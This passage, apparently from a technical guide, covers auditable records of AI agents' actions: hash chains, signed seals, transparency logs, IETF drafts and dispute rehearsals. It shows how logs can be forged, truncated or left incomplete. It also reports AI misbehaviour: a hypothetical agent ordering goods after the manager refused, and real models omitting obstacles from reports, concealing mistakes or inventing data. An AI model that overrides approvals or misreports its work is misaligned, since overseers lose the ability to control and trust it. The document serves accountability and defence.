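An entry written before the order goes out can't contain the supplier's reply, so the recorder needs to add a second entry when the reply arrives. Without it, the record proves only that the agent tried to place the order. Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.* Family*, proposes writing the entry after the action. That entry can include the result from the start, but a crash between the action and the entry could leave an order with no record. For purchases, writing both entries seems worth the small extra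 effort.

### A chain of four entries

A hash chain is a common way to protect entries once they exist. Each link is the hash of the new entry together with the previous link:

```
h_k = H(h_{k-1}, e_k)
```

Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, which is impractical to compute by hand, but a toy function shows how the chain works. Multiply the previous link by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. Suppose the firm's log of the glove order starts from the value 5:

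| k | Entry | Number in the entry | Link h_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of the session | — | 5 |
| 1 | The manager asks for 40 cases | 40 | 75 |
| 2 | The agent shows her an order for 400 | 400 | 925 |
| 3 | Her answer (0 for no, 1 for yes) | 0 | 475 |
| 4 | The agent orders 400 cases | 400 | 725 |

This log would be damaging to the firm because the agent placed the order even though the manager said no. Suppose someone at the firm changes the manager's answer in entry 3 from 0 to 1. Anyone who checks the chain will compute 7 × 925 + 1 = 6,476, keep 476, and find 475 in the log, so verification fails at entry 3.

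The forger could replace 475 with 476. The check would then fail at entry 4, because 7 × 476 + 400 = 3,732, which gives 732 instead of 725. If the forger also replaces 725 with 732, every line matches again, and only someone who knows that the chain used to end in 725 can detect the change.

The toy function is too weak for real use, because the forger could keep the last link at 725 by also changing entry 4 to 393 cases. With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a different set of entries that ends in the same value.

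### K-Veritas

Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, a recording tool in which an outside server signs both ends of the chain. When a session begins, the server signs a first block that contains the rule *D*, the session's identity and the start time. This block's hash replaces the 5 in the toy example. A recorder at each agent's tool boundary then adds an entry for every selected action before the action takes effect. When the session closes, the server signs the last link as a seal. A verifier checks both signatures, recomputes every link and reports the first entry that fails.

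Because the server signs *D* at the start, the firm can't narrow the rule after a dispute begins and claim it never meant to record approvals. The server receives only hashes, so its operator doesn't see the orders.

Several agents can share one record. If the glove agent starts a price-comparison agent, the entry for that action names the new sub-agent, and each of the sub-agent's entries names both agents. A verifier can use these entries to work out which agent started which, even if several independent agents have their own sub-agents. Moving an action from one agent to another, or hiding a sub-agent, would break the chain. But the record covers only agents that run under the same recorder. If the price-comparison agent belongs to another company, the record would contain the request to it and its reply, but not what it did in between.

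K-Veritas was designed first for research, to tie the numbers in a paper to the computer run that produced them. Keita and Homan present sealed records in detail only for machine-learning experiments, and they give no measurements for the agent version.

### Cutting the end or rewriting the whole chain

If someone deletes entry 4 from the toy log, the remaining links, 5, 75, 925 and 475, are all correct. The firm could present this shorter log as proof that no order followed the manager's refusal. An outside signature on the last link, such as K-Veritas's seal, reveals the deletion.

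Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, uses a checkpoint, a signed statement of the last entry's number and hash, to detect whether the end of a log is missing. The checkpoint may carry the operator's own signature, so it is most useful if someone else received it before the dispute. If the operator withholds both the end of the log and the checkpoint, the records it hands over show no sign of the omission. Old checkpoints also remain valid, so one signed after entry 3 would match a log cut off after that entry. Toraman therefore requires a verifier without a usable checkpoint to report that it can't tell whether the end is missing.

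Rewriting the whole chain is harder to detect. The forger who changed entry 3 and recomputed the later links produced a log with no errors. If the firm holds the signing key, it can sign the new version, or keep two versions and show them to different people. The remedy is anchoring, or giving the latest link to an outsider while the session is still running. If the cleaning company received the link 725 just after the order, a log that ends in 732 would not match.

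The less often the operator anchors the chain, the more time there is to forge entries. In K-Veritas, as Keita and Homan describe it, the server signs only the start and the end, so an operator who controls the computer could rewrite the entries in between and recompute the links before asking for the seal. A ten-minute session leaves little time for this, but a purchasing agent might run for weeks. The firm could close the session after each order, or send out the current link every time the agent spends money.

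The outsider could be a transparency log, a register that allows only additions and issues a receipt for each entry. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) recommends one for consequential actions because nobody can later deny that a registered entry existed. Toraman points out that a receipt alone doesn't show that everyone sees the same register. Someone also has to monitor the register and check that each new version contains the old one.

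### Actions that never reach the log

An order that bypasses the log leaves no record to alter or cut. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a hash chain helps when the software that writes the log is at fault. They added a chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made the agent's software write false records. In 14 runs, the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had not produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it protects whatever the software writes, true or false.

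Logs can also have gaps without any intent to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, unmodified. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log lacked tool calls the model had requested. SWE-agent had refused the replies containing those calls, often because a reply contained several calls at once, and had recorded neither the replies nor the refusals. The refused calls never ran, so the damage was limited, but a reader of the log couldn't have known anything was missing.

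Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They used a language model to read the source code, and a model from another company gave the same result.

Zhao proves that records held only by the audited party can't rule out an omitted violation. Suppose the software firm says that the manager approved every order over £5,000, and its log contains two such orders, both approved. Two different histories would fit that log:

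| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Two large orders, both approved | The same two orders, and a third that nobody approved |
| The firm's log | Two approved orders | Two approved orders |
| The supplier's record | Two orders | Three orders |
| The firm's claim | True | False |

The firm's log alone isn't enough to tell the two histories apart, as in Zhao's proof about approvals, so a reliable method can only answer that the claim is undecidable. Signatures and outside checkpoints on the firm's entries don't change this, because leaving out the third order doesn't affect them. In Zhao's example of the unlogged fourth email, the agent's signed and chained log still verifies.

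The result applies only to supporting a claim. An auditor can disprove the firm's claim with a single order that has no approval in a complete and independent record of approvals. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have revealed any violation. The supplier's records cover only orders placed with that supplier, so if the agent can buy elsewhere, the auditor needs records from something every purchase must pass through, such as a payment account.

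Zhao's proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that outside record-keepers are accurate. Relaxing either assumption would make the auditor's job harder. Even an honest firm with a perfect log can be unable to prove that the log is complete. The proof doesn't imply that operators usually hide things.

This also limits what a recorder at the tool boundary can prove to an outsider. K-Veritas may record every order that passes through it, but the manager has to take the firm's word that the agent had no other route to the supplier. She could remove that doubt by having her own company run the gateway that holds the supplier password. The agent would send each order to the gateway, which would log it and forward it to the supplier. Zhao recommends a similar arrangement, in which consequential actions pass through a component that the agent doesn't control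 and that writes its own record.

Dai and colleagues tested a second record of this kind. They logged the agent's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed, all outside the agent's own software. They checked this record against the agent's log, and the log against the record. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The method is simple and the results are very good, but these were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so a purchasing agent would need its own test.

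### PunkGo's record on the user's own computer

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers. Zhang's program for keeping one, PunkGo, uses a Merkle tree instead of a chain. It hashes each entry and then combines the hashes in pairs until only one value, the root, is left:

```
             root
           /      \
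       h(1,2)    h(3,4)
       /   \      /   \
      e1   e2    e3   e4
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper supplies the entry, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash h(1,2). The checker computes the root from these and compares it with the root on file. A company could therefore prove one order to a supplier without revealing its other orders. A related proof shows that an old version of the log is the beginning of a newer one, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect whether the log has been rewritten.

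Keeping the record adds little overhead. In a log of 10,000 entries, the proof for one entry takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. On a desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of about 0.7 milliseconds to record a read and 1.3 milliseconds to record a change, and it handled about 400 actions a second. An agent that made 1,000 changes would spend about 1.3 seconds a day recording them. Zhang couldn't finish a test with 100,000 entries, because the program reloads all the earlier hashes whenever it adds an entry. A company with many customers would need a version that fixes this.

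Zhang argues that PunkGo records every permitted action that an agent submits and has the budget for, but an agent can leave an action out by not submitting it. An agent runs a program first and reports the result afterwards. PunkGo checks the format of the report but not whether it is true. If the agent reports nothing, there is no entry, so relying on PunkGo is close to telling the agent to log itself. The record is still useful for proving what the agent reported and when.

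PunkGo also doesn't log actions that it refuses. If a rule stopped the glove agent from ordering 400 cases, the log would not show the attempt, though the attempt might be the first sign of planted text. Zhang acknowledges that security logs usually include failed attempts and says that PunkGo could add them as an option. PunkGo does record when it holds an action for a person's approval and how that person responds, so the log would include the manager's refusal.

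### Drafts at the IETF

Several people have proposed that the IETF, which publishes internet standards such as OAuth, standardise formats for recording agents' actions. The drafts discussed here are individual proposals, not adopted standards. Many of them build on SCITT, an IETF design for transparency logs that accept signed statements. SCITT deliberately leaves the meaning of those statements for others to define, according to *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The drafts are meant to define it for agents.

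The proposals differ most on who should write the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each party to keep its own record. The user's software would record requests and approvals, the agent would record its actions and hand-overs, and outside services would record what they received. A shared identifier would connect the entries. Kühlewind and Birkholz reject relying on the agent's record alone because an agent that records itself "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party".

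In one of their examples, a user asks for a cheap flight, agents from a booking agency and an airline handle the request, and she gets a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Records from all the parties could show where the request went wrong. For the glove order, the same approach would preserve both the manager's original request and the order as the supplier received it. It could also help with denials of receipt, which the firm can't resolve from its own log.

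Toraman and Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, focus on the individual entry, a signed receipt that anyone with the right key can check offline. Sahu says that a verifier with only the receipts and the signer's public key can detect the deletion of any earlier receipt. Toraman's narrower claim is more accurate, because removing receipts from the end leaves a valid chain. Toraman also says that a receipt doesn't prove that a named person approved the exact action or that the action had its intended physical effect.

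*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) gives the log to an independent custodian, which is safer when the operator may be a party to the dispute. That draft expired in October 2026. A draft of *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), the format Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer for conversations, expired in August. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a working group to develop common formats. The formats will probably change, but a team building an agent now can already decide who will keep each record.

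### When the operator controls the computer

A recorder is only as trustworthy as the computer it runs on. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a modified operating system can feed false information to K-Veritas, and that malicious firmware can do the same at a deeper level. Zhang excludes attackers with administrator rights, who could stop PunkGo, edit its database and build a new tree. In the glove dispute, the software firm has those rights, so this exclusion removes the protection that the manager needs. On a personal computer, the user has them, and a shop would have little reason to trust a log that its customer could rewrite.

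Special hardware could reduce the problem by making the recorder harder to modify. Some processors have an isolated area that can prove to outsiders which program is running in it. Both K-Veritas and PunkGo list such hardware as future work. Even with it, the recorder can still receive false information.

A copy held by someone else is usually more practical, and the model's provider may already have one. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from 84 of their runs, and every copy matched their ledger exactly. An operator who rewrote its ledger would have to explain why the provider's copy differed. In the glove dispute, the provider's copy might contain the manager's request and the catalogue page, if the provider still had it and agreed to release it.

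The provider's copy can also be wrong, because it contains only what the agent's software sent. Dai and colleagues built software that changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result. They detected the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, because they had separately recorded how the test process ended. If the firm's software changed 40 to 400 before passing on the manager's request, the provider would also record 400, so the manager would need her own copy of what she typed.

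Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture can't help if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties that keep records collude. Anyone who steals an outside server's signing key can also produce valid records of things that never happened. Keita and Homan suggest changing keys regularly and using several independent servers. For the glove agent, the firm could prevent many disputes more simply by sending the cleaning company a signed copy of every approval and order as it happens, so that the firm would gain nothing by changing its own log later.

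### What to leave out and when to delete the rest

More detailed records are more useful in a dispute, but they also reveal more about the people involved, and some users have good reasons to want deniability. Zhao recommends that an outside record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim. For the £5,000 limit, those fields would be the supplier, product, quantity, price, time, approval and agent. The record should leave out the manager's other messages, and no log should contain passwords or full card numbers.

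Logging too few fields is also a mistake. Zhao points out that one IETF draft requires logs to include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log of glove orders without quantities would add a little privacy but be useless in this dispute.

A shared log can store a hash while the companies keep the contents. An order is easy to guess, so the companies should add a long random number before hashing it and store that number with the order. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even a bare hash reveals that something happened at a certain time, and that a shared identifier lets services connect a user's activities. They suggest encrypting the identifier or using a different one for each service.

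Storing contents separately also lets a company delete the order and leave its hash in place, whereas removing the whole entry would break the chain. Zhang proposes encrypting each person's entries with a separate key, so that destroying the key makes the entries unreadable without changing the tree. PunkGo doesn't do this yet.

A team should keep each item until the last date on which someone could dispute the action, plus enough time to request the evidence. For EU payments, that means longer than the 13-month reporting period. For business orders, it could mean several years, depending on the contract and the law that governs it. A schedule for the glove agent might look like this:

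| Item | Who keeps it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Order, approval screen and the manager's answer | Software firm and cleaning company | After the deadline for a contract claim |
| The manager's request and the pages the agent read before ordering | Software firm | After the same deadline |
| Pages from searches that led to no order | Software firm | After a week |
| Hashes, outside signatures and the public keys needed to check them | Both companies | After the last item they protect |

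If the firm deletes evidence without a schedule, an adjudicator may suspect that it had something to hide. The firm should publish a deletion schedule in advance, log each deletion, and stop deleting anything related to an order once someone disputes that order. It should also ask how long the supplier keeps its records. If the supplier deletes them after six months, the firm's own log may be the only evidence in a dispute that arises in the seventh month.

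## Testing whether the evidence would settle a dispute

A team can test whether its evidence would settle a dispute by rehearsing one. One person denies a past action, and a second person, who had no part in the action, judges the denial using only the stored evidence. Without a rehearsal, the team can keep every record for as long as its deletion schedule specifies and still find out from a customer complaint that nobody can tell from the records who is right.

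### Running a rehearsal

Customers wanted most of their past orders, so denying those orders tests only false denials. A judge who always sided with the operator would get a perfect score on those cases. The team therefore also has to stage some true denials, for example by placing test orders with the approval step switched off. Someone other than the judge records what really happened.

Before the judge opens any records, the team writes down the exact denial, the records that bear on it, who wrote each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao uses a worksheet like this to check claims about agents. Fixing the rule first stops people from changing it to fit what the judge finds.

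The judge then answers four questions:

1. Did the action happen?
2. Who did it, meaning which agent, run by which operator, for which user?
3. What did it contain, such as the product, quantity and price?
4. Who authorised it, within what limits, and was that before it took effect?

For each question, the judge decides whether the evidence refutes the denial, confirms it or leaves it undecided, and names the records behind the verdict. If the verdict is "undecided", the judge also names the record that would have settled the question. No question covers what the user intended, because records can't fully prove that. The judge can at most establish what the user saw before approving, which the fourth question covers.

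A reasonable pass mark is the right verdict on every denial in scope, within an hour and without help from the engineers who built the system. "Undecided" would usually count as a failure, though a milder one than a wrong verdict, because the team learns from it what to record next time. In some rehearsals the team should remove a record on purpose, so that "undecided" is the right answer. Zhao proposes a similar test of the worksheet method but hasn't run it. Researchers would plant known violations, delete fields or whole records, and count the correct verdicts and the false accusations.

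Ten successful rehearsals are weaker evidence than they seem. If the records would mislead a judge in a quarter of disputes, there would still be about a 1 in 18 chance of all ten rehearsals succeeding (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). With twenty rehearsals, the chance falls to about 1 in 315.

### Common reasons for failure

Even a full set of genuine records can mislead if they describe different versions of the same thing. Tiltack and colleagues give the example of a claim that someone edits after it has been approved, while the approval and the evidence still refer to the old wording. Similarly, the manager might approve a basket of 40 cases, which the agent then changes to 400. If the judge matches the approval to the order by order number alone, the manager will appear to have approved 400. The approval needs to include the quantity or a hash of the exact basket.

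Evidence can also exist but be out of reach, perhaps because it is on a former employee's laptop or nobody has the decryption key. So the judge should fetch each record the way an outsider would in a real dispute. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checker that looks up the source an agent cites for each claim. In one example, the checker rejects an agent's claim to have emailed a report because it can't retrieve the cited source.

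A gap in the records is easy to mistake for proof that an action was not approved. In one of Zhao's examples, a firm loses an hour of its authorisation log while moving to new storage, and no surviving record shows an approval for an email sent by its agent. The judge should return "undecided", because the approval may have been recorded in the lost hour, and should report the lost log as a separate failure.

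Some rehearsals fail only because the judge needed an explanation that the log didn't contain, such as an engineer's remark that a field always reads "approved" in test mode. That engineer may have left by the time a real dispute arises, so the explanation should be stored with the log.

### The glove order with three sets of evidence

Suppose the team stages the glove order so that nobody approves the 400 cases, but a bug makes the software firm's log record an approval, so the manager's denial is true. The agent signs the order, and the supplier keeps the signed copy.

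The judge first gets only the agent's log, then the supplier's record as well, and finally a grant that the manager signed with her own key. The grant lets the agent order gloves for up to £5,000 at a time, and the agent attaches it to every order. The companies have agreed that the manager must sign any exception separately.

| Denial | Agent's log only | With the supplier's record | With the signed grant too |
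|---|---|---|---|
| Firm: "Our agent ordered 40 cases." | Refuted only if the firm's own log shows 400 | Refuted, unless someone stole the agent's key | Refuted, with the same exception |
| Manager: "I never let it order gloves." | Undecided | Undecided | Refuted, unless someone else used her key |
| Manager: "It couldn't spend more than £5,000." | Undecided | Undecided | Confirmed, unless the firm has a signed exception |
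| Manager: "I never approved 400 cases." | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided, but the firm has no valid approval |
| Supplier: "Nobody told us about a limit." | Undecided | Undecided | Refuted if the supplier's copy includes the grant |

The log alone is the most dangerous of the three, because it contains an approval and a judge who took it at face value would wrongly find against the manager. It is better evidence against the firm, which can hardly dispute an entry of 400 in its own log.

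The supplier's record settles what the agent ordered but contains nothing about the approval, because the supplier never saw the approval screen. The supplier also isn't neutral, since it wants payment for 400 cases. Without the agent's signature on the order, the judge would have to consider whether the supplier had changed the number.

If the agent had later tried to cancel, a signed receipt would make it hard for the supplier to deny receiving the cancellation. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) cautions that a verified receipt authenticates only the receiver's statement. The receipt does not establish that anyone read the message or acted on it.

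Even with the grant, the judge can't tell whether the manager clicked "approve" on the firm's screen. But the answer no longer affects who had authority, because a click wasn't enough for an order of £18,400. The judge only has to check whether the firm has her second signature.

This rule can also protect a dishonest manager. Suppose the team stages the order again, and this time she clicks "approve" and then denies it. All three sets of evidence look the same as before, so she wins the dispute. The firm can prevent this by making its ordering tool refuse any order over the limit until the second signature arrives.

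### How much of an action the records recover

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of whether a record is good enough to reconstruct what an agent did. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that the record preserves for each of those actions.

For example, if a glove agent takes 20 relevant actions and its log contains 19 of them, coverage is 95%. If each entry should have five fields and every entry lacks only the quantity, fidelity is 80%. Despite these high scores, nobody could use the log to settle a dispute about quantity. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if no relevant entry contains a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed that rule. A team should therefore calculate fidelity for each field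 as well as on average.

Keeping good records needn't slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Its records included the full arguments and output, but only part of the chain of people and agents behind each call.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, measured which kinds of evidence settle which claims. They call evidence sufficient for a claim if it meets this condition:

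```
For any two possible histories:
    if they leave the same evidence,
    the claim has the same answer in both
```

By the same reasoning as in Zhao's proof about approvals, the firm's log fails this test for the claim "the manager approved 400 cases". Zhu and Chang applied the test to simulated hotel sales between buyer and seller agents, with 12 claims about matters such as the seller's profit and whether every version of the experiment used the same rules:

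| Evidence | Claims it can settle |
|---|---|
| Final results only | 0 of 12 |
| Transcript and final results | 0 of 12 |
| Generic signed receipt | 0 of 12 |
| Detailed record of each sale, including private data | 6 of 12 |
| The full ClaimReceipt record, with the experiment's plan | 12 of 12 |

The perfect score is unsurprising, because the record was designed to fit these 12 claims. The score of zero for signed receipts is more informative, because the receipts left out details that the claims depended on.

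They also ran 30 new sales and fixed the list of expected records in advance. When they withheld the last record, their checker reported that it could no longer confirm that the set was complete. When they withheld the buyers' private data instead, it confirmed that all 30 records were there but couldn't verify the claims about money. Keeping these records added 0.021% to the time the model took and used 9.9 kilobytes per sale. However, one operator held all the keys, and the checker would have missed any sale that was never listed. The cleaning company could use the same approach by issuing a numbered ticket for each order before the agent places it, so that a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing record.

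A judge also has to find the relevant entries. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a tool that links an agent's final claims to the files, actions and checks behind them. In one of their two case studies, a coding agent reported a passing test run. The links showed that its first tests had covered the main feature and that it had added a separate test for missing data later. Such links would save a judge from reading the whole log, but a model draws them and can get them wrong, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records visible. They did not measure how often the links were correct.

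### Finding the agent and step at fault

When several agents work together, the judge may also have to find out which one caused the problem. Early results were poor. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2%.

Dai and colleagues reported much higher scores in 2026, but on a different task. The task was to say what software fault a single coding agent had addressed and whether it had fixed it. With the agent's record, three models named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. These figures don't show that models can now identify the responsible agent in a group.

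The same readers were bad at judging the evidence itself. All three overestimated how much of what they cited rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. They also struggled to notice when someone had carefully changed one item in a record:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
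| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The wording of the question also mattered. Dai and colleagues planted a false sentence in each of 14 records. Claude flagged all 14 when asked whether each record was faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report every time. A rehearsal should therefore ask the judge explicitly whether the record can be trusted.

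It is even better to have a program compare the agent's log with an independent record and show the judge the differences. In one test by Dai and colleagues, this method found 109 of 115 alterations in five log formats. With the exemptions they had set beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records, though a later test with rules fixed in advance had no false alarms. A team should try the comparison on its own ordinary logs before using a mismatch to accuse anyone.

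If the logs are gone, it may be possible to tell which agent wrote a text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a faint statistical pattern in each agent's word choices. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, the method scored only 22% to 24% on a measure of attribution at the level of whole agents, though other methods scored at most 4%. The operator has to add the pattern in advance, and the pattern can show which agent wrote a message but not whether anyone allowed the purchase.

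### How reliable agents' own reports are

In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, most runs that left files unread ended in a misleading report, and Replit's agent wrongly told its user that he couldn't recover his data. Newer models still have this problem. The two models that OpenAI released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

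According to the same passage, the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, so a model can give less complete accounts of its work without behaving worse overall.

OpenAI had already cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays an Axios story, describes models that concealed mistakes and invented missing historical data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. Incidents in training don't show how often a released model does this.

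The whole glove dispute could have arisen because the agent left an obstacle out of its report. Suppose the supplier had stopped selling fewer than 400 cases at a time. The agent might have ordered the minimum and reported, "Done. I reordered the gloves as you asked." The manager would not know why 400 cases arrived, although the supplier's reply to the agent would explain it.

A rehearsal can test whether the judge relies too much on the agent's own account. The judge first reaches a verdict without the agent's closing message, then reads the message and decides again. If the verdict changes even though the judge has seen no new records, the judge is treating the agent's account as proof.

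### When the evidence is inconclusive

Some disputes will remain undecided, and whoever has the burden of proof then normally bears the loss. Companies that trade regularly can agree on a better rule in advance. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings in which several organisations accept common rules for their agents from open environments with no central authority. An agent that buys from unfamiliar websites is in an open environment, so its operator might reasonably set it a much lower spending limit.

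A cancellation window can prevent the loss before anyone has to prove anything. The supplier could hold any order more than three times the usual size for 24 hours and notify the cleaning company at an address the agent can't access. If the manager cancels in time, the cleaning company saves £16,560, whether or not she had approved the order. Urgent orders would need a way around the delay. If silence counts as acceptance under the contract, the company must make sure someone reads these notices when the manager is on holiday.

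For orders that go through, the contract can place the loss on whoever could most easily have kept the missing evidence. The software firm ran the approval screen, so it would pay if it couldn't produce a valid approval. This gives the firm a reason to keep good records. Likewise, the cleaning company should pay if it loses evidence that only it held.

Splitting the loss equally is simpler but rewards lying. A woman who falsely denied ordering a €900 printer and kept it would gain €450, while an honest user would lose €450 on a printer she never wanted. Requiring the buyer to return the goods reduces both problems. If the supplier took back the 360 extra cases of gloves for a 15% fee, only that fee, £2,484, would remain in dispute.

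Arbitration is better suited to large losses. If it cost £3,000, it could be worthwhile for a £16,560 dispute but not for a £2,484 one. An arbitrator can weigh incomplete evidence and may hold missing records against the party that should have kept them, as the tribunal did with Air Canada.

All three companies should agree to the same arbitration. Otherwise, the cleaning company might lose to the supplier because the order had a valid signature, and then fail to recover the loss from the software firm because the cleaning company couldn't prove that the approval was missing. Companies have less freedom in contracts with consumers, since payment law may give customers rights they can't sign away.

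The parties should also check that they understand the rules the same way. Zhu and Chang gave their specification to a language model and asked it to predict the verdicts in 11 cases. The planned test failed, and in an informal rerun the model got only three right. Before signing, the cleaning company, the software firm and the supplier could separately apply their draft contract to the glove order and then compare their answers.

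If the firm pays under such a rule, the settlement should state that nobody established whether the manager approved the order. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls for stating what a record does not establish. Without that statement, someone reading the file a year later might take the payment as proof that the agent skipped the approval step.
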